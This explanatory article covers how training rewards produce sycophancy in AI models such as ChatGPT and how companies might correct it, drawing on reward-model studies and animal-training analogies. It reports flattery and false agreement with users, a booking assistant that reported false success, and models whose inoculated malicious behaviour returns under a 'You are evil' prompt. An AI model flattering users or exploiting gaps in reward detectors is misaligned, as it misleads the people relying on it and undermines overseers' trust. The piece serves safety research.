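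After GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, staff looked at where the word occurred. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Compared with all other responses, its rate of mentions per response was higher by a factor of

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

This evidence linked the behavior to the personality but did not yet show that the personality's reward was responsible. The personality also had its own system prompt, which told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. That prompt was a cue that could have encouraged mentions of goblins even if training had not reinforced them.

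OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the scores of outputs that the model had written for the same task during training, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Comparing outputs for the same task controls for the possibility that some tasks might both prompt mentions of goblins and earn high scores. But the outputs with goblins may also have been funnier, and the reward may have favored the humor. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the otherwise unchanged text again would help test this, but OpenAI doesn't report doing so. The 76.2% figure also doesn't measure how large the advantage was.

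The last step was to explain why goblins also appeared outside the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from responses with the prompt to responses without it. It also found many creature words in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. This suggests that the habit also spread through training data, because some of a model's outputs become training examples for later models. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

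All of this evidence is correlational because OpenAI was studying models it had already trained. For instance, some other reward that applied in both settings could have caused the parallel rise. Retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026 reduced goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking, but it removed the cue without changing the model's training. OpenAI also removed the suspect reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Because it made both changes, a later decline wouldn't show which one worked. GPT-5.5 had also started training before OpenAI found the cause. For Codex, OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress the goblin mentions.

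The Nerdy reward is still the most likely origin of the words. It favored them and applied where they were most common, and the evidence from fine-tuning data explains how they could persist after the reward ended.

### Retraining with one signal removed

Researchers could settle the cause by training two copies of the model from the same starting point, with the same prompts and settings, and leaving the suspected reward out of one. For the goblins, it would be better to train four versions, one for each combination of including or omitting the reward and the filtered data. Each version needs several runs because randomness in training can make runs with the same setup produce different results.

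A test of thumbs ratings would work the same way. Suppose false agreement starts at 20% and rises to 35% after training with all the rewards, but only to 24% after training without the thumbs signal. Including that signal would then account for 11 of the 15 added points, and the company would have to look for other causes of the remaining four.

Removing one signal at a time can mislead when several act together. In the earlier illustration of the GPT-4o update, flattery outscored frankness only when all three changes were combined. Removing any one of them would make the frank reply score higher again, so each change would seem to be the whole cause when tested this way. Adding the changes one at a time would make each look harmless. Only testing all eight combinations would show that the effect required all three changes.

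Full retraining is expensive, so a company could begin by rescoring replies it already has. Say a flattering reply gets 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.8 for predicted thumbs, while a frank one gets 0.7 and 0.4. Adding the thumbs score to helpfulness at a weight of 0.6 gives totals of 0.98 and 0.94, so the flattering reply ranks first. Without the thumbs score, the frank reply ranks first, 0.7 to 0.5. Repeating this over thousands of prompts would show how often the thumbs score changes which reply ranks first, but not how common flattery would become after the model trained on that score.

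Meta's experiment with hearts was a removal test because its baseline version gave hearts no weight. The experiment is good evidence that hearts caused the extra goodbyes, but it did not measure false agreement or giving in to users.

The closest public equivalent for caving is Blank and colleagues' work on the open model OLMo 3, which tested parts of the preference data rather than user ratings. Training produced the full increase in caving when it used only the pairs in which a large model wrote the preferred reply and a small model wrote the rejected one. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 judged replies from a pool of 23 models, and training on only those pairs produced less than half of that increase.

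The researchers then replaced the two writers and trained 15 more versions. The more readily the preferred writer caved compared with the rejected one, the more the trained model caved. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' caving rates accounted for 76% of the variation between versions. This is stronger evidence than removing the suspected cause once, because the behavior changed by degrees as it did. Training a model only to imitate the preferred replies, with no rejected ones for contrast, produced less than half of the usual increase in caving, so the model learned to cave mainly from the comparison between the two writers.

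### Giving the same rewards without the dependence

Taking away a reward, such as a score for flattery, also reduces the total reward the model gets and gives the remaining signals more influence. A yoked control avoids these side effects by keeping the rewards but no longer making them depend on the behavior.

In a yoked experiment published in 1967, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave electric shocks to pairs of dogs. One dog could end each shock by pressing a panel. Its yoked partner received shocks of the same number and length, but its panel did nothing. When the dogs could later escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier, most of the yoked dogs failed to learn to do so.

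*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) applied the design to language models. Two copies of a small model played a game in which they chose A or B twice. One copy usually earned a reward for answering B and then A, while the other received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Using copies removes an old weakness of the animal version, in which the two partners are different individuals.

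Both copies had learned the B-then-A sequence before the experiment. Across eight pairs, the copies whose rewards depended on the sequence gave it in 4,039 of 4,096 games, while the yoked copies gave it in 634. Both copies in each pair received identical rewards, so rewards alone weren't enough to maintain the behavior. Part of the gap came from a small penalty that Schulz attached to starting with B. The yoked copies' rewards didn't depend on the sequence and so didn't offset the penalty, and these copies learned to avoid starting with B.

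Schulz mainly asked whether a model learns differently later if its earlier rewards depended on its answers. Copies with such rewards improved about 4 percentage points more on a new task than the other copies, and they had a similar advantage even when both trained on identical, prewritten answers. The models had at most 1.7 billion weights and played button games, so the results don't show what maintains any habit in a commercial assistant.

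To test whether thumbs ratings reinforce flattery, a company could train two copies of its assistant, one normally and one with the ratings shuffled among the replies to each prompt. If flattery grows only in the first copy, the thumbs ratings are rewarding it. If it grows equally in both, the cause is something the copies share, such as another reward. Shuffled ratings add noise that could slow learning from the other signals, so the company should compare the result with a test that removes the thumbs ratings entirely.

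### Tools for finding what the data rewards

Every test so far requires a guess about which feature of a reply is being rewarded. Some likely features are already familiar. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five high-quality reward models still had biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence, and also favored the styles of particular models. To find biases that are harder to guess, *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to propose and refine candidates, and found that a leading open reward model often mistakenly favored replies with redundant spacing.

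Three other recent tools produce readable descriptions of what people or reward models prefer. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) starts with people's choices between two replies. It represents each reply's meaning as a list of numbers, subtracts one list from the other, and trains a small neural network to summarize the difference with a few of 32 features. A language model then describes each feature in plain words, and a statistical model estimates how much the feature changes a reply's chance of being chosen, after accounting for length.

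In the Community Alignment data, replies that were optimistic and omitted criticism won 12 percentage points more often. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points. Mentioning sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points in Community Alignment, but apparently because it was irrelevant to the questions, not because the annotators disliked it. A reward model might not capture that distinction and could penalize mentions of sustainability everywhere.

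OpenAI's tool analyzes a reward model instead of the original choices. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write grading rubrics. An AI judge uses each rubric to choose one reply from each pair, and a rubric scores higher when the judge's choices match the reward model's. The researchers compared a reward model trained on the preferences of people similar to ChatGPT users with one trained on the preferences of experts who knew OpenAI's policies.

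The rubric for ordinary users described a preference for replies that accept the user's premise and confidently confirm it. It also rated concrete output highly "even if minor inaccuracies" were present, while the expert rubric penalized invented details. This difference fits the suspicion that ordinary feedback rewards sycophancy, but it may partly be because the two groups saw different prompts and replies.

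*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests each explanation by experiment. If the proposed explanation is that a reward model gives higher scores for friendly validation, an AI editor adds validation to the lower-scoring reply and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes only if the first score rises and the second falls. This resembles a functional analysis of the score itself, and OpenAI could have used this kind of check on "goblin".

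| Tool | What it explains | How accurate it is |
|---|---|---|
| Movva and colleagues | People's choices | Gets 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing; matches 60% of annotators' stated reasons, against 33% for random features |
| Sodhi and colleagues | A reward model's choices | About 76% agreement on new pairs, where guessing would get 50% |
| He and colleagues | A reward model's choices | 38–48% of explanations pass both edits, against 35–38% for GPT-4o's |

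More than half of the explanations in He and colleagues' tests therefore failed in at least one direction, even after the researchers had trained the tool on the results of such edits. Some of those failures may have come from imperfect edits, since it is hard to remove friendliness from a reply without changing anything else. The 76% for OpenAI's tool applies to a whole rubric, which can score well even if some of its lines are wrong, so an auditor should treat each line as a hypothesis.

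Movva and colleagues' tool can detect a preference for enthusiasm, but it is poorly suited to detecting a preference for false agreement, which matters for sycophancy. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their numerical representations probably don't capture whether a reply is correct.

The researchers also note that their features only correlate with people's choices, but they tested one case by retraining. Their tool had identified Chatbot Arena votes that favored harmful answers over refusals. They reversed the 1,000 clearest cases and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would get 25%), with no measurable loss elsewhere. This confirms that those votes had taught the reward model to prefer harmful answers to refusals, although the researchers didn't train an assistant with it.

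Finding no reward for caving is weaker evidence than finding one. Blank and colleagues used one method to select the examples that should have increased caving the most, but training on them had little more effect than training on a random subset. The preference for caving seems to have been spread thinly over the whole dataset. An auditor who finds no reward for caving should still measure how often the model caves before and after training on the data.

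## Choosing a correction

Once a company knows which reward maintains its assistant's flattery, it can remove that reward or try to outweigh it by rewarding a better behavior. The animal trainer Karen Pryor prefers the second approach and thinks owners spend too long looking for explanations. In *The Eight Ways of Changing Behavior* (2009), she tells them to identify the behavior, "not the cause of the behavior", and then reinforce something that will replace it.

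That works if the new reward is strong enough. But some remedies only work on one cause, so it still helps a company to know the cause. For example, taking thumbs ratings out of training won't do much about flattery that the model learned earlier from the examples it imitated.

### Stopping the reward

The simplest way to stop a dog from begging at the table is to stop feeding it there. Pryor thinks this method, called extinction, also suits people's verbal habits, such as whining and teasing (quoted from her book in Time's *8 influence techniques*).

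A company can remove a reward signal or give it less weight. In the earlier example, training raised the assistant's agreement with a false claim from 20% to 65%. If thumbs ratings accounted for the whole reward gap, training with half their original weight would raise agreement to only 40%, and training without them would leave it at 20%.

Those figures assume that the company returns to the version it had before using the ratings. If it continues from the version that agrees 65% of the time, removing the ratings only stops agreement from rising further. Agreement and correction then earn the same reward, so the reweighting formula leaves their proportions unchanged. Unlike a dog, which gradually begs less when begging fails, a model keeps a habit until training favors something else. Another signal, such as a reward for correct answers, may reduce agreement, but how much depends on its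 weight.

OpenAI reverted to an earlier version of GPT-4o when it withdrew the April 2025 update. Reverting is fast, but it loses any other improvements in the update, and the earlier version may have the same fault, as OpenAI's did.

Removing ratings also discards information, including complaints about errors that AI judges miss. Reducing their weight keeps some of that information but may not reduce the harm proportionally. In Meta's experiment, most of the extra goodbyes remained with the smaller weight on hearts, even though most of the extra hearts disappeared.

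Removing a feedback signal is the best choice in an emergency, or when the signal mostly measures pleasure or time spent and adds little that other signals don't cover. Removal is usually safer than keeping a bad reward and trying to offset it with general safety examples or filtering, which failed in Williams and colleagues' simulations. The unwanted behavior can still come back, so the company has to keep testing for it.

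### Taking away only the reward for agreement

A trainer can also keep giving the reward but stop making it depend on the unwanted behavior. Dog owners trained by Pfaller-Sadovsky and colleagues did this by giving their dogs attention or objects on a timer, whether or not the dogs jumped.

An agreement penalty does something similar for a model. User ratings still count, but the company subtracts the extra reward that they give to false agreement. Shapira and colleagues define the corrected reward as

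$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,A(x,y)$$

where $A$ is 1 if the reply agrees with a false claim in the prompt and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. Prompts that contain no false claim keep their original rewards. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right)$$

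Here $m_{\text{agree}}$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the agreeing replies that the model gave before training, and $m_{\text{correct}}$ is the same average over its corrections. If corrections already have the higher average, the logarithm is negative and the penalty is zero.

In the dog groomer's case, every agreeing reply earned $\Delta$ and every correction earned 0, so the ratio is $e^{\beta\Delta}$ and the penalty is exactly $\Delta$. With this penalty, agreement and correction earn the same reward, and the model's agreement rate stays at 20% instead of rising to 65%. A penalty half that size would let it rise to 40%.

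Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree no more often than the original, this penalty produces the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. But it only keeps agreement at its original level. If the original model already flatters people, the company needs a larger penalty to improve on it. A penalty of one and a half times the gap would lower the groomer's assistant's rate of agreement to about 8%.

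Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers also derive a single penalty for all prompts with a false claim. This keeps average agreement from rising, although agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

The difficult part is the detector, which has to recognize both that a claim is false and that a reply endorses it. A reply such as "Exciting! Let's get you more bookings" accepts that the grooming business is profitable without mentioning profit. Suppose that the detector misses one in five agreeing replies, and that the penalty equals the gap. The replies it misses keep their full reward, so they become much more common:

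| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement the detector catches | 16% | 13% |
| Agreement the detector misses | 4% | 24% |
| Total agreement | 20% | 36% |

If the company measured its progress with the same detector, it would see agreement fall from 16% to 13% even though agreement had nearly doubled. It should measure the result with a different detector or human graders.

In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tried an early version of such a penalty. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to detect sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity as it scored a reply, and subtracted the probe's score from the reward. The probe needed only about 400 training examples. Training on opinion questions alone led it to classify any agreement as sycophancy, so the researchers added questions with correct answers, including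 some that the user got right.

In a test of the penalty, a model commented on poems after the user said "I really like the poem" or "I really dislike the poem", or gave no opinion. When a reward model called UltraRM picked the best of up to 32 comments, the user's opinion influenced the comments more as the number of candidates grew. With the penalty, it influenced them less.

A model trained against a second reward model, Starling-RM, became only slightly more sycophantic, and using Starling-RM to select replies reduced sycophancy even without the penalty. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM may have avoided people's bias because it learned from AI-generated preferences, or that it may have been too small to learn the bias. A company should therefore test its own reward model for sycophancy before assuming that it needs a penalty.

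That 2024 test used selection and didn't retrain the assistant. Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with their penalty either. The nearest test in a product is GPT-5, which OpenAI trained using sycophancy grades as a reward. GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o in the company's own tests, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the grades may account for only part of the drop.

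A penalty makes the most sense when the ratings contain information worth keeping and the fault is easy to detect. It is well suited to agreement with an incorrect sum but not to excessive praise for a novel, because graders will disagree about how much praise the novel deserves.

### Rewarding an alternative

In differential reinforcement, the trainer rewards a chosen alternative and doesn't reward the unwanted behavior. If a show dog sniffs the ground, Pryor recommends rewarding it for keeping its nose up, which it can't do while sniffing the ground. The trainer rewards the dog for two steps with its nose up, then three, then five, until it can cross the whole ring that way.

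*Using Owner Return as a Reinforcer to Operantly Treat Separation-Related Problem Behavior* (Feuerbacher and Muir, 2020) tested this approach on five dogs that barked, whined or destroyed things when left alone. Before treatment, these behaviors started an average of 27 seconds after the owner left. The researchers coached the owners to reward good behavior by coming back and spending a minute with the dog. The next absence was longer if the dog had behaved well and shorter if it hadn't.

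All five dogs improved, but after four sessions of 30 to 60 minutes, only one could stay alone for more than five minutes without trouble. The study had no untreated dogs for comparison, so some of the five may have improved simply from getting used to short absences.

At first, the owners came back whenever the dog had avoided the unwanted behavior for long enough. For two dogs, they later switched to rewarding specific good behavior. Feuerbacher and Muir describe a trade-off between these methods. Rewarding the absence of a problem is easy to start, but it can reward another bad behavior that the dog does in the meantime. Rewarding a specific alternative avoids this, but the dog has to learn the alternative first.

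The same trade-off applies to an assistant. If the company rewards any reply that isn't sycophantic, the assistant may learn to be evasive or to contradict everyone. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant began discouraging people from booking at all after a filter stopped it from reporting false success. The company could set a more specific target by rewarding accurate, kind disagreement. For example, the assistant might say, "People clearly want this service, but each visit costs 55 dollars and brings in 40, so more bookings would mean bigger losses."

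This reward works only if the model already corrects users kindly fairly often. Suppose the groomer's assistant agrees 20% of the time, corrects kindly 20% of the time and corrects bluntly 60% of the time. Agreement earns enough reward to rise to 65% if nothing else is rewarded ($\beta\Delta = 2$). If the company rewards kind corrections one and a half times as much, training raises agreement to only 24%, while kind corrections rise to 66%. But if kind corrections start at 1% of replies, agreement still rises to 60%, because training has too few of them to reward. In that case, the company should first add examples of kind corrections to supervised fine-tuning.

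Training on better answers has reduced sycophancy on some topics but not others. Papadatos and Freedman describe an earlier experiment in which researchers fine-tuned four models on survey questions paired with correct answers that didn't depend on the user's opinion. Sycophancy fell by an average of 20% on similar questions, but there was no such improvement on questions about politics and philosophy. An assistant that learns to be frank about business plans may therefore still tell people what they want to hear about their symptoms.

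A dog that has learned to sit in a class at the park may not sit at home, and an AI may likewise fail to apply a correction in new situations. *Alignment Fine-Tuning* recommends that training vary every detail that shouldn't affect the response, and that each session include similar cases that need opposite responses. For the groomer's assistant, this would mean mixing profitable plans with unprofitable ones and varying how excited the user sounds.

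Rewarding an alternative should usually be the first choice when a company can describe a good reply, because it can work whether the flattery came from ratings or from earlier training. The main difficulty is grading, since someone has to judge whether each correction is accurate and kind. The comparison with the show dog is also imperfect, because a reply can correct an error and still overpraise the plan. A company that wants to reduce both uncorrected errors and overpraise has to grade for both.

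### Putting the behavior on cue

Pryor's most surprising method is to train the unwanted behavior deliberately. A dog owner rewards the dog for jumping up on command, ignores jumping at any other time, and then almost never gives the command. Pryor calls this "elegant" but says most people can't bring themselves to try it.

The evidence is limited. Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* reproduces the abstract of a 2022 experiment with one pet dog that jumped up and took hold of people with its mouth. After training, the dog reliably did both in response to new cues, and did other things in the situations that used to trigger those behaviors.

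The nearest AI method is *inoculation prompting*. The company adds a request for the unwanted behavior to its training prompts, then leaves the request out when people use the model. The company hopes the model will connect the behavior with the request and not adopt it as a general habit.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025) tested this on sycophancy with a small model, Gemma 2B. In every training example, a user proposed a correct answer to a math problem, and the assistant praised the user and confirmed the answer. The model learned to confirm wrong answers too. Ratings could have the same effect if users mostly reward agreement when they are right.

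Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts made the model confirm fewer wrong answers, and most of the instructions that worked reduced math accuracy only slightly. But the effect depended heavily on wording, and changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Most instructions to praise the user reduced praise but not false agreement. The two seem to need separate corrections, which is another reason to define them separately.

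The researchers suggest trying each instruction on the model before training and choosing one that strongly brings out the unwanted behavior. In the sycophancy test, the amount of sycophancy an instruction produced before training had a correlation of 0.57 with how well it worked later. Instructions that produced no extra sycophancy never worked, but three that produced a lot of it didn't work well either.

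*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports a similar test on much larger models, with examples of good behavior without the request also mixed in. This makes the method more like Pryor's, which teaches the dog what to do both with and without the cue. The share of wrong answers that the model confirmed fell from 29.8% to 17.7% on Qwen3.6-27B, but only from 14.9% to 14.7% on OLMo-3.1-32B. The paper's main subject is a version that replaces the English request with a special token that users can't type. This version worked well on some other behaviors, but Qwen still confirmed 27.4% of wrong answers.

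Inoculation doesn't remove the behavior. In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained models on insecure code after telling them to be malicious. The models behaved normally by default, but a prompt as simple as "You are evil" brought the bad behavior back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt was more likely to do this if it put the model into an internal state close to its state during training, and that similar wording predicted this less reliably.

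This weakness is especially serious for sycophancy. Few people tell an assistant to be evil, but many say they love their own idea and hope the assistant agrees. If the model has learned to flatter on request, an excited message may be close enough to a request to trigger flattery. These studies did not test ordinary excited messages, so a company should test the model on them before relying on the method.

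Inoculation is easy to apply because it changes only the training prompts. However, the company has to know which behavior to request, and Wichers and colleagues tested it only on models trained to imitate examples, not on models trained with reinforcement learning. It also made two of their six models more likely to misbehave when asked. It is best used as a backup when a company has to train on flawed examples it can't clean. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic used inoculation as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview and in high-risk parts of training for Claude Opus 4.6.

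### Marking the right part of a reply

Many animal trainers use a marker, usually a click, so that a late reward doesn't reinforce the wrong behavior. *Alignment Fine-Tuning* proposes two ways to adapt this idea. The first is to let people rate parts of a reply, so the groomer could approve the marketing tips and reject the praise. The second is to let the model retry immediately. When a rat chooses the wrong door, the neuroscientist shows it where the food was and repeats the trial. A model could likewise answer the same prompt again, or resume from just before its mistake, and earn a reward for doing better. Raters could also choose a better reply from about ten that the model had considered.

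These proposals are untested, and the neuroscientist who made them says they are not an AI researcher. The neuroscientist is most enthusiastic about a different proposal, which is to begin feedback training very early, while the model is still learning from text. That idea is more speculative. The neuroscientist thinks young mammals learn well partly because evolution has made them flexible while they depend on their parents, but a model has no such stage.

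Even in animals, the evidence for markers is mixed. The review *Function matters* found no benefit from adding a click to food in four of five studies. The fifth showed an improvement, but a tone also followed incorrect responses, which could explain it. In *The click is not the trick* (2021), Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues taught 90 dogs to sit and stay for increasingly long periods. Dogs that received only food did better than those that also heard a spoken marker.

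Most of that research involved simple tasks with an immediate reward, where a marker adds little. Lazarowski, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of marker training for detection dogs*, used a harder task. They trained 28 young Labradors to find a scent, then sit close to it and face it until the reward came. The click came about one second after a correct response, and the ball came more than three seconds after it. Dogs that heard the click completed the last stage of training in an average of 36 trials, compared with 68 for the others.

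The marker click made the dogs more precise about showing where the scent was, but no better at finding it. They faced the right box 92% of the time, compared with 69% without the click. One dog trained without the click began lifting a paw when responding, probably because the ball had arrived while it was lifting a paw.

A marker would help a model by making feedback more precise, not by reducing delay. In the closest published test, the Qwen Team labeled separate stretches of a coding agent's work, and the model trained with these labels solved more problems than one trained without them. This supports rating smaller parts of the work, but the comparison model had no feedback labels at all, so the gain may come from the feedback itself rather than its precision.

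Since few users give any rating, few will highlight individual sentences. Paid raters or AI graders would have to do most of the highlighting, so highlighting makes sense mainly for long replies that mix good and bad parts. Retries are more useful when the model can already produce a better answer some of the time.

### Waiting for the outcome

A company can wait to reward a reply until the user knows how the advice turned out. This should make ratings more accurate, but people rarely come back to rate it, and the company may have replaced the model by then.

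*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes simulating the outcome instead, a method called *hindsight simulation*. After the user reads the reply and makes a decision, an AI model predicts what happens next, and the evaluator sees the prediction before rating the reply. For the groomer, the model might predict that 60 visits in a month will lose 900 dollars in total.

The simulated future doesn't have to be perfectly accurate to help. When people rate a reply immediately, their rating depends partly on what they expect to happen, and the assistant can raise that expectation by exaggerating. In hindsight simulation, a model predicts the outcome without access to the assistant's reply, so the assistant can still influence what the user decides to do but can't make the result of that decision look better.

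Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants on feedback from a simulated customer, given either right after the conversation or after the customer learned how the purchase turned out. They then had 200 people each shop with one of two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant which products met it. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again.

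| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers' regret | 64% | 23% |

The value of a decision was −1 if the person bought a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 if they bought nothing, and positive if they bought a product that met it. The cheapest product that met the requirement had the highest value. Regret was the rate at which buyers chose to return the product.

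People rated the two assistants almost the same before the outcome, so an A/B test of immediate ratings would have given no reason to prefer the more truthful one.

The gains may be smaller outside a store. A list of product features determined whether each purchase succeeded, and the assistant's answers were written in advance. Nobody can look up whether a business or a relationship will succeed, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of events will need better simulations. The effect on sycophancy elsewhere was small. On a general test where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700, and the version trained on hindsight scored 0.667.

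Having answers rated in hindsight is worth the extra work for advice that people act on, such as what to buy or whether to take a job. It isn't worth it for a question about the meaning of a word, because the user has nothing more to learn about the outcome after reading the answer.

### Choosing whose judgment to use

All of these methods depend on someone recognizing a good reply. If Shapira and colleagues are right that people reward sycophancy more in their own conversations, a company could reduce the problem by asking independent raters to judge some of the replies. But nobody has tested this directly, and independent raters can be fooled too, as the paid evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study were.

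Independent raters also don't know what the user needed. A reasonable compromise would be to ask them whether a reply is correct and ask users whether it was useful. When a computer can check the answer, as with the groomer's loss per visit, the company doesn't need to ask either group about that. Wen and colleagues found that models misled people much less often when training rewarded correct answers instead of approval.

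AI raters are cheaper, and Starling-RM offers weak evidence that they can be less biased toward agreement. The evidence is weak because the AI that supplied Starling-RM's training preferences was somewhat sycophantic. AI raters also miss many of the errors that users catch.

The company can leave reactions out of training when their meaning is unclear. This discards some real approval, but it can be well worthwhile when failures are common. In Kongsilp's shopping experiments, a system that checked whether a reaction gave a clear verdict before interpreting it missed more real acceptances but counted far fewer failures as successes.

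In a hypothetical set of 100 purchase attempts, 13 succeed and 87 end with the customer giving up or complaining politely. At the error rates Kongsilp measured, the original reader would pass about 9 successes and 14 failures to training, so about 60% of the "good" examples would be bad. The stricter reader would pass about 8 successes and 1 failure, or about 10% bad examples. However, it would also provide less than half as much training data and favor customers who say clearly what they think. The company should check that it isn't ignoring everyone who expresses disappointment indirectly.

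### What one user can do

Users can't retrain the assistant, but they can change the information it receives before it answers. The most useful habit is to ask without revealing the answer they want. In Papadatos and Freedman's tests, the model trained against Starling-RM gave more positive feedback on 70% of poems when the user claimed to like them than when the user gave no opinion. That share fell to 7% when the user claimed to dislike them.

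The groomer could replace "I'm about to launch this and I'm so excited, what do you think?" with "Does this business make or lose money on each visit? Show the calculation." For work that is harder to check, the user can present it as a stranger's and ask for its biggest weakness. If the answer matters, the user can ask again in a new chat, state the opposite opinion, and give little weight to a verdict that changes with it.

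Adding a warning such as "I may be wrong" is probably less reliable than leaving the opinion out. Wichers and colleagues tried seven warnings of this kind on the small model they had made sycophantic, and even the best one helped only slightly. Today's assistants may respond better to such warnings, but asking a neutral question takes no extra effort.

Stored memory can reveal the answer a user hopes for even when the question doesn't. Users should review it occasionally and delete notes about beliefs they no longer hold or plans they want judged fairly. They can turn memory off for an important question. Telling the assistant when a correction has convinced them also helps. In Bensal and colleagues' simulations, notes from one memory system misled models far less often when the user had conceded the point.

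Ratings matter less to the person who gives them, because one click doesn't change the next answer and has only a tiny effect on later models. They are still worth giving carefully. A user should check the facts before clicking, ignore how pleasant the reply was, and skip the rating if they can't tell whether the reply is right. When a reply mixes good tips with undeserved praise, a written comment can separate them, for example "The marketing tips are useful, but you missed that I lose 15 dollars a visit." Submitting feedback can also give the company permission to keep the whole conversation and train on it, so it is better not to rate chats that contain anything private.

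## Checking that the behavior does not return

This month's version of the groomer's assistant might correct a losing business plan, and the next version might praise it again. Treated behaviors return often enough that behavior analysts have separate names for the ways this happens. Most of their evidence comes from laboratory animals and children in clinics, and only some of it has a counterpart in language models.

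### When the reward first stops

A dog that no longer gets food for begging may beg harder before it gives up. Behavior analysts call this an *extinction burst*, and it is less common than owners are often told. Lerman and Iwata (1995), in *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment*, found bursts in 24% of 113 data sets. They occurred in 36% of cases when extinction was the only treatment and in 12% when clinicians combined it with other procedures.

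Even those figures may be too high. *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* (Briggs, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes the rule for identifying a burst. The behavior has to be more frequent in at least one of the first three sessions of extinction than in any of the last five sessions before it. If the behavior fluctuated randomly around a constant level, the highest of those eight sessions would be one of the three extinction sessions $3/8 = 37.5\%$ of the time. Extinction normally reduces the behavior, which makes a false alarm less likely, but some of the bursts were probably chance fluctuations. The rule can also miss a burst that lasts only a few minutes.

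Nobody seems to have shown an extinction burst, a temporary increase in a behavior after its reward stops, in a language model. The reweighting formula gives no reason to expect one, since removing the reward for agreement leaves the model agreeing with users as often as before. A burst is more likely among the users. People who enjoyed the flattery lose something when it stops, as some did with GPT-5, and they may click thumbs-down more often for a while. A company that trains on those clicks is rewarding flattery again. It should keep ratings from the first few weeks out of training until someone has checked the replies that people disliked.

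### Return after a delay

Some extinguished behavior comes back after a break without any new reward, which is called *spontaneous recovery*. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes a study by Quirk in which rats' extinguished fear returned more strongly as the delay grew from 0 to 14 days.

Rewarded behavior can also return after it has declined. *Post-retrieval Extinction Prevents Reconsolidation of Methamphetamine Memory Traces* describes rats that earned methamphetamine for 14 days by poking their noses into a hole. Researchers then withheld the drug until the poking declined, a procedure called extinction. After four weeks in their home cages, rats that had gone through ordinary extinction resumed poking, but those that had received a brief reminder of the drug cue an hour before each extinction session did not.

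A longer wait doesn't always make recovery stronger. According to *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, one study found weaker recovery after four weeks than after one day, and another found no effect of delay.

An unwanted behavior can't return on its own in a deployed model, because time doesn't change the model's weights. If the same version flatters people more in June than in April, something around it has changed, such as the system prompt, the stored memories or the questions people ask. The company can rerun April's test prompts under April's settings to help narrow this down. If the results match April's, the model is the same and the company should look at those other changes.

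### Return in a new setting

*Renewal* is the return of a behavior when the surroundings change. In the simplest laboratory design, rats learn a fear in one chamber, lose it in a second chamber with a different floor and smell, and then return to the first. The fear comes back, although nothing unpleasant has happened since.

In *Renewal of challenging behavior in an intensive outpatient clinic*, Aggarwal, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) looked for renewal in the records of 98 patients, mostly children, whose problems included aggression and destroying things. The patients went through 749 changes of person, place or task during treatment, while the rewards stayed the same. The behavior increased after 25% of the changes, and 70 patients had at least one increase. It increased slightly more often after a new task (27%) than after a new person (25%) or place (23%), but those differences could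 be due to chance.

Aggarwal and colleagues used the same kind of three-against-five rule, so some of these increases may also have been due to bad days. But where the behavior increased, it was rarely back to its earlier level five sessions later, which random variation wouldn't easily explain.

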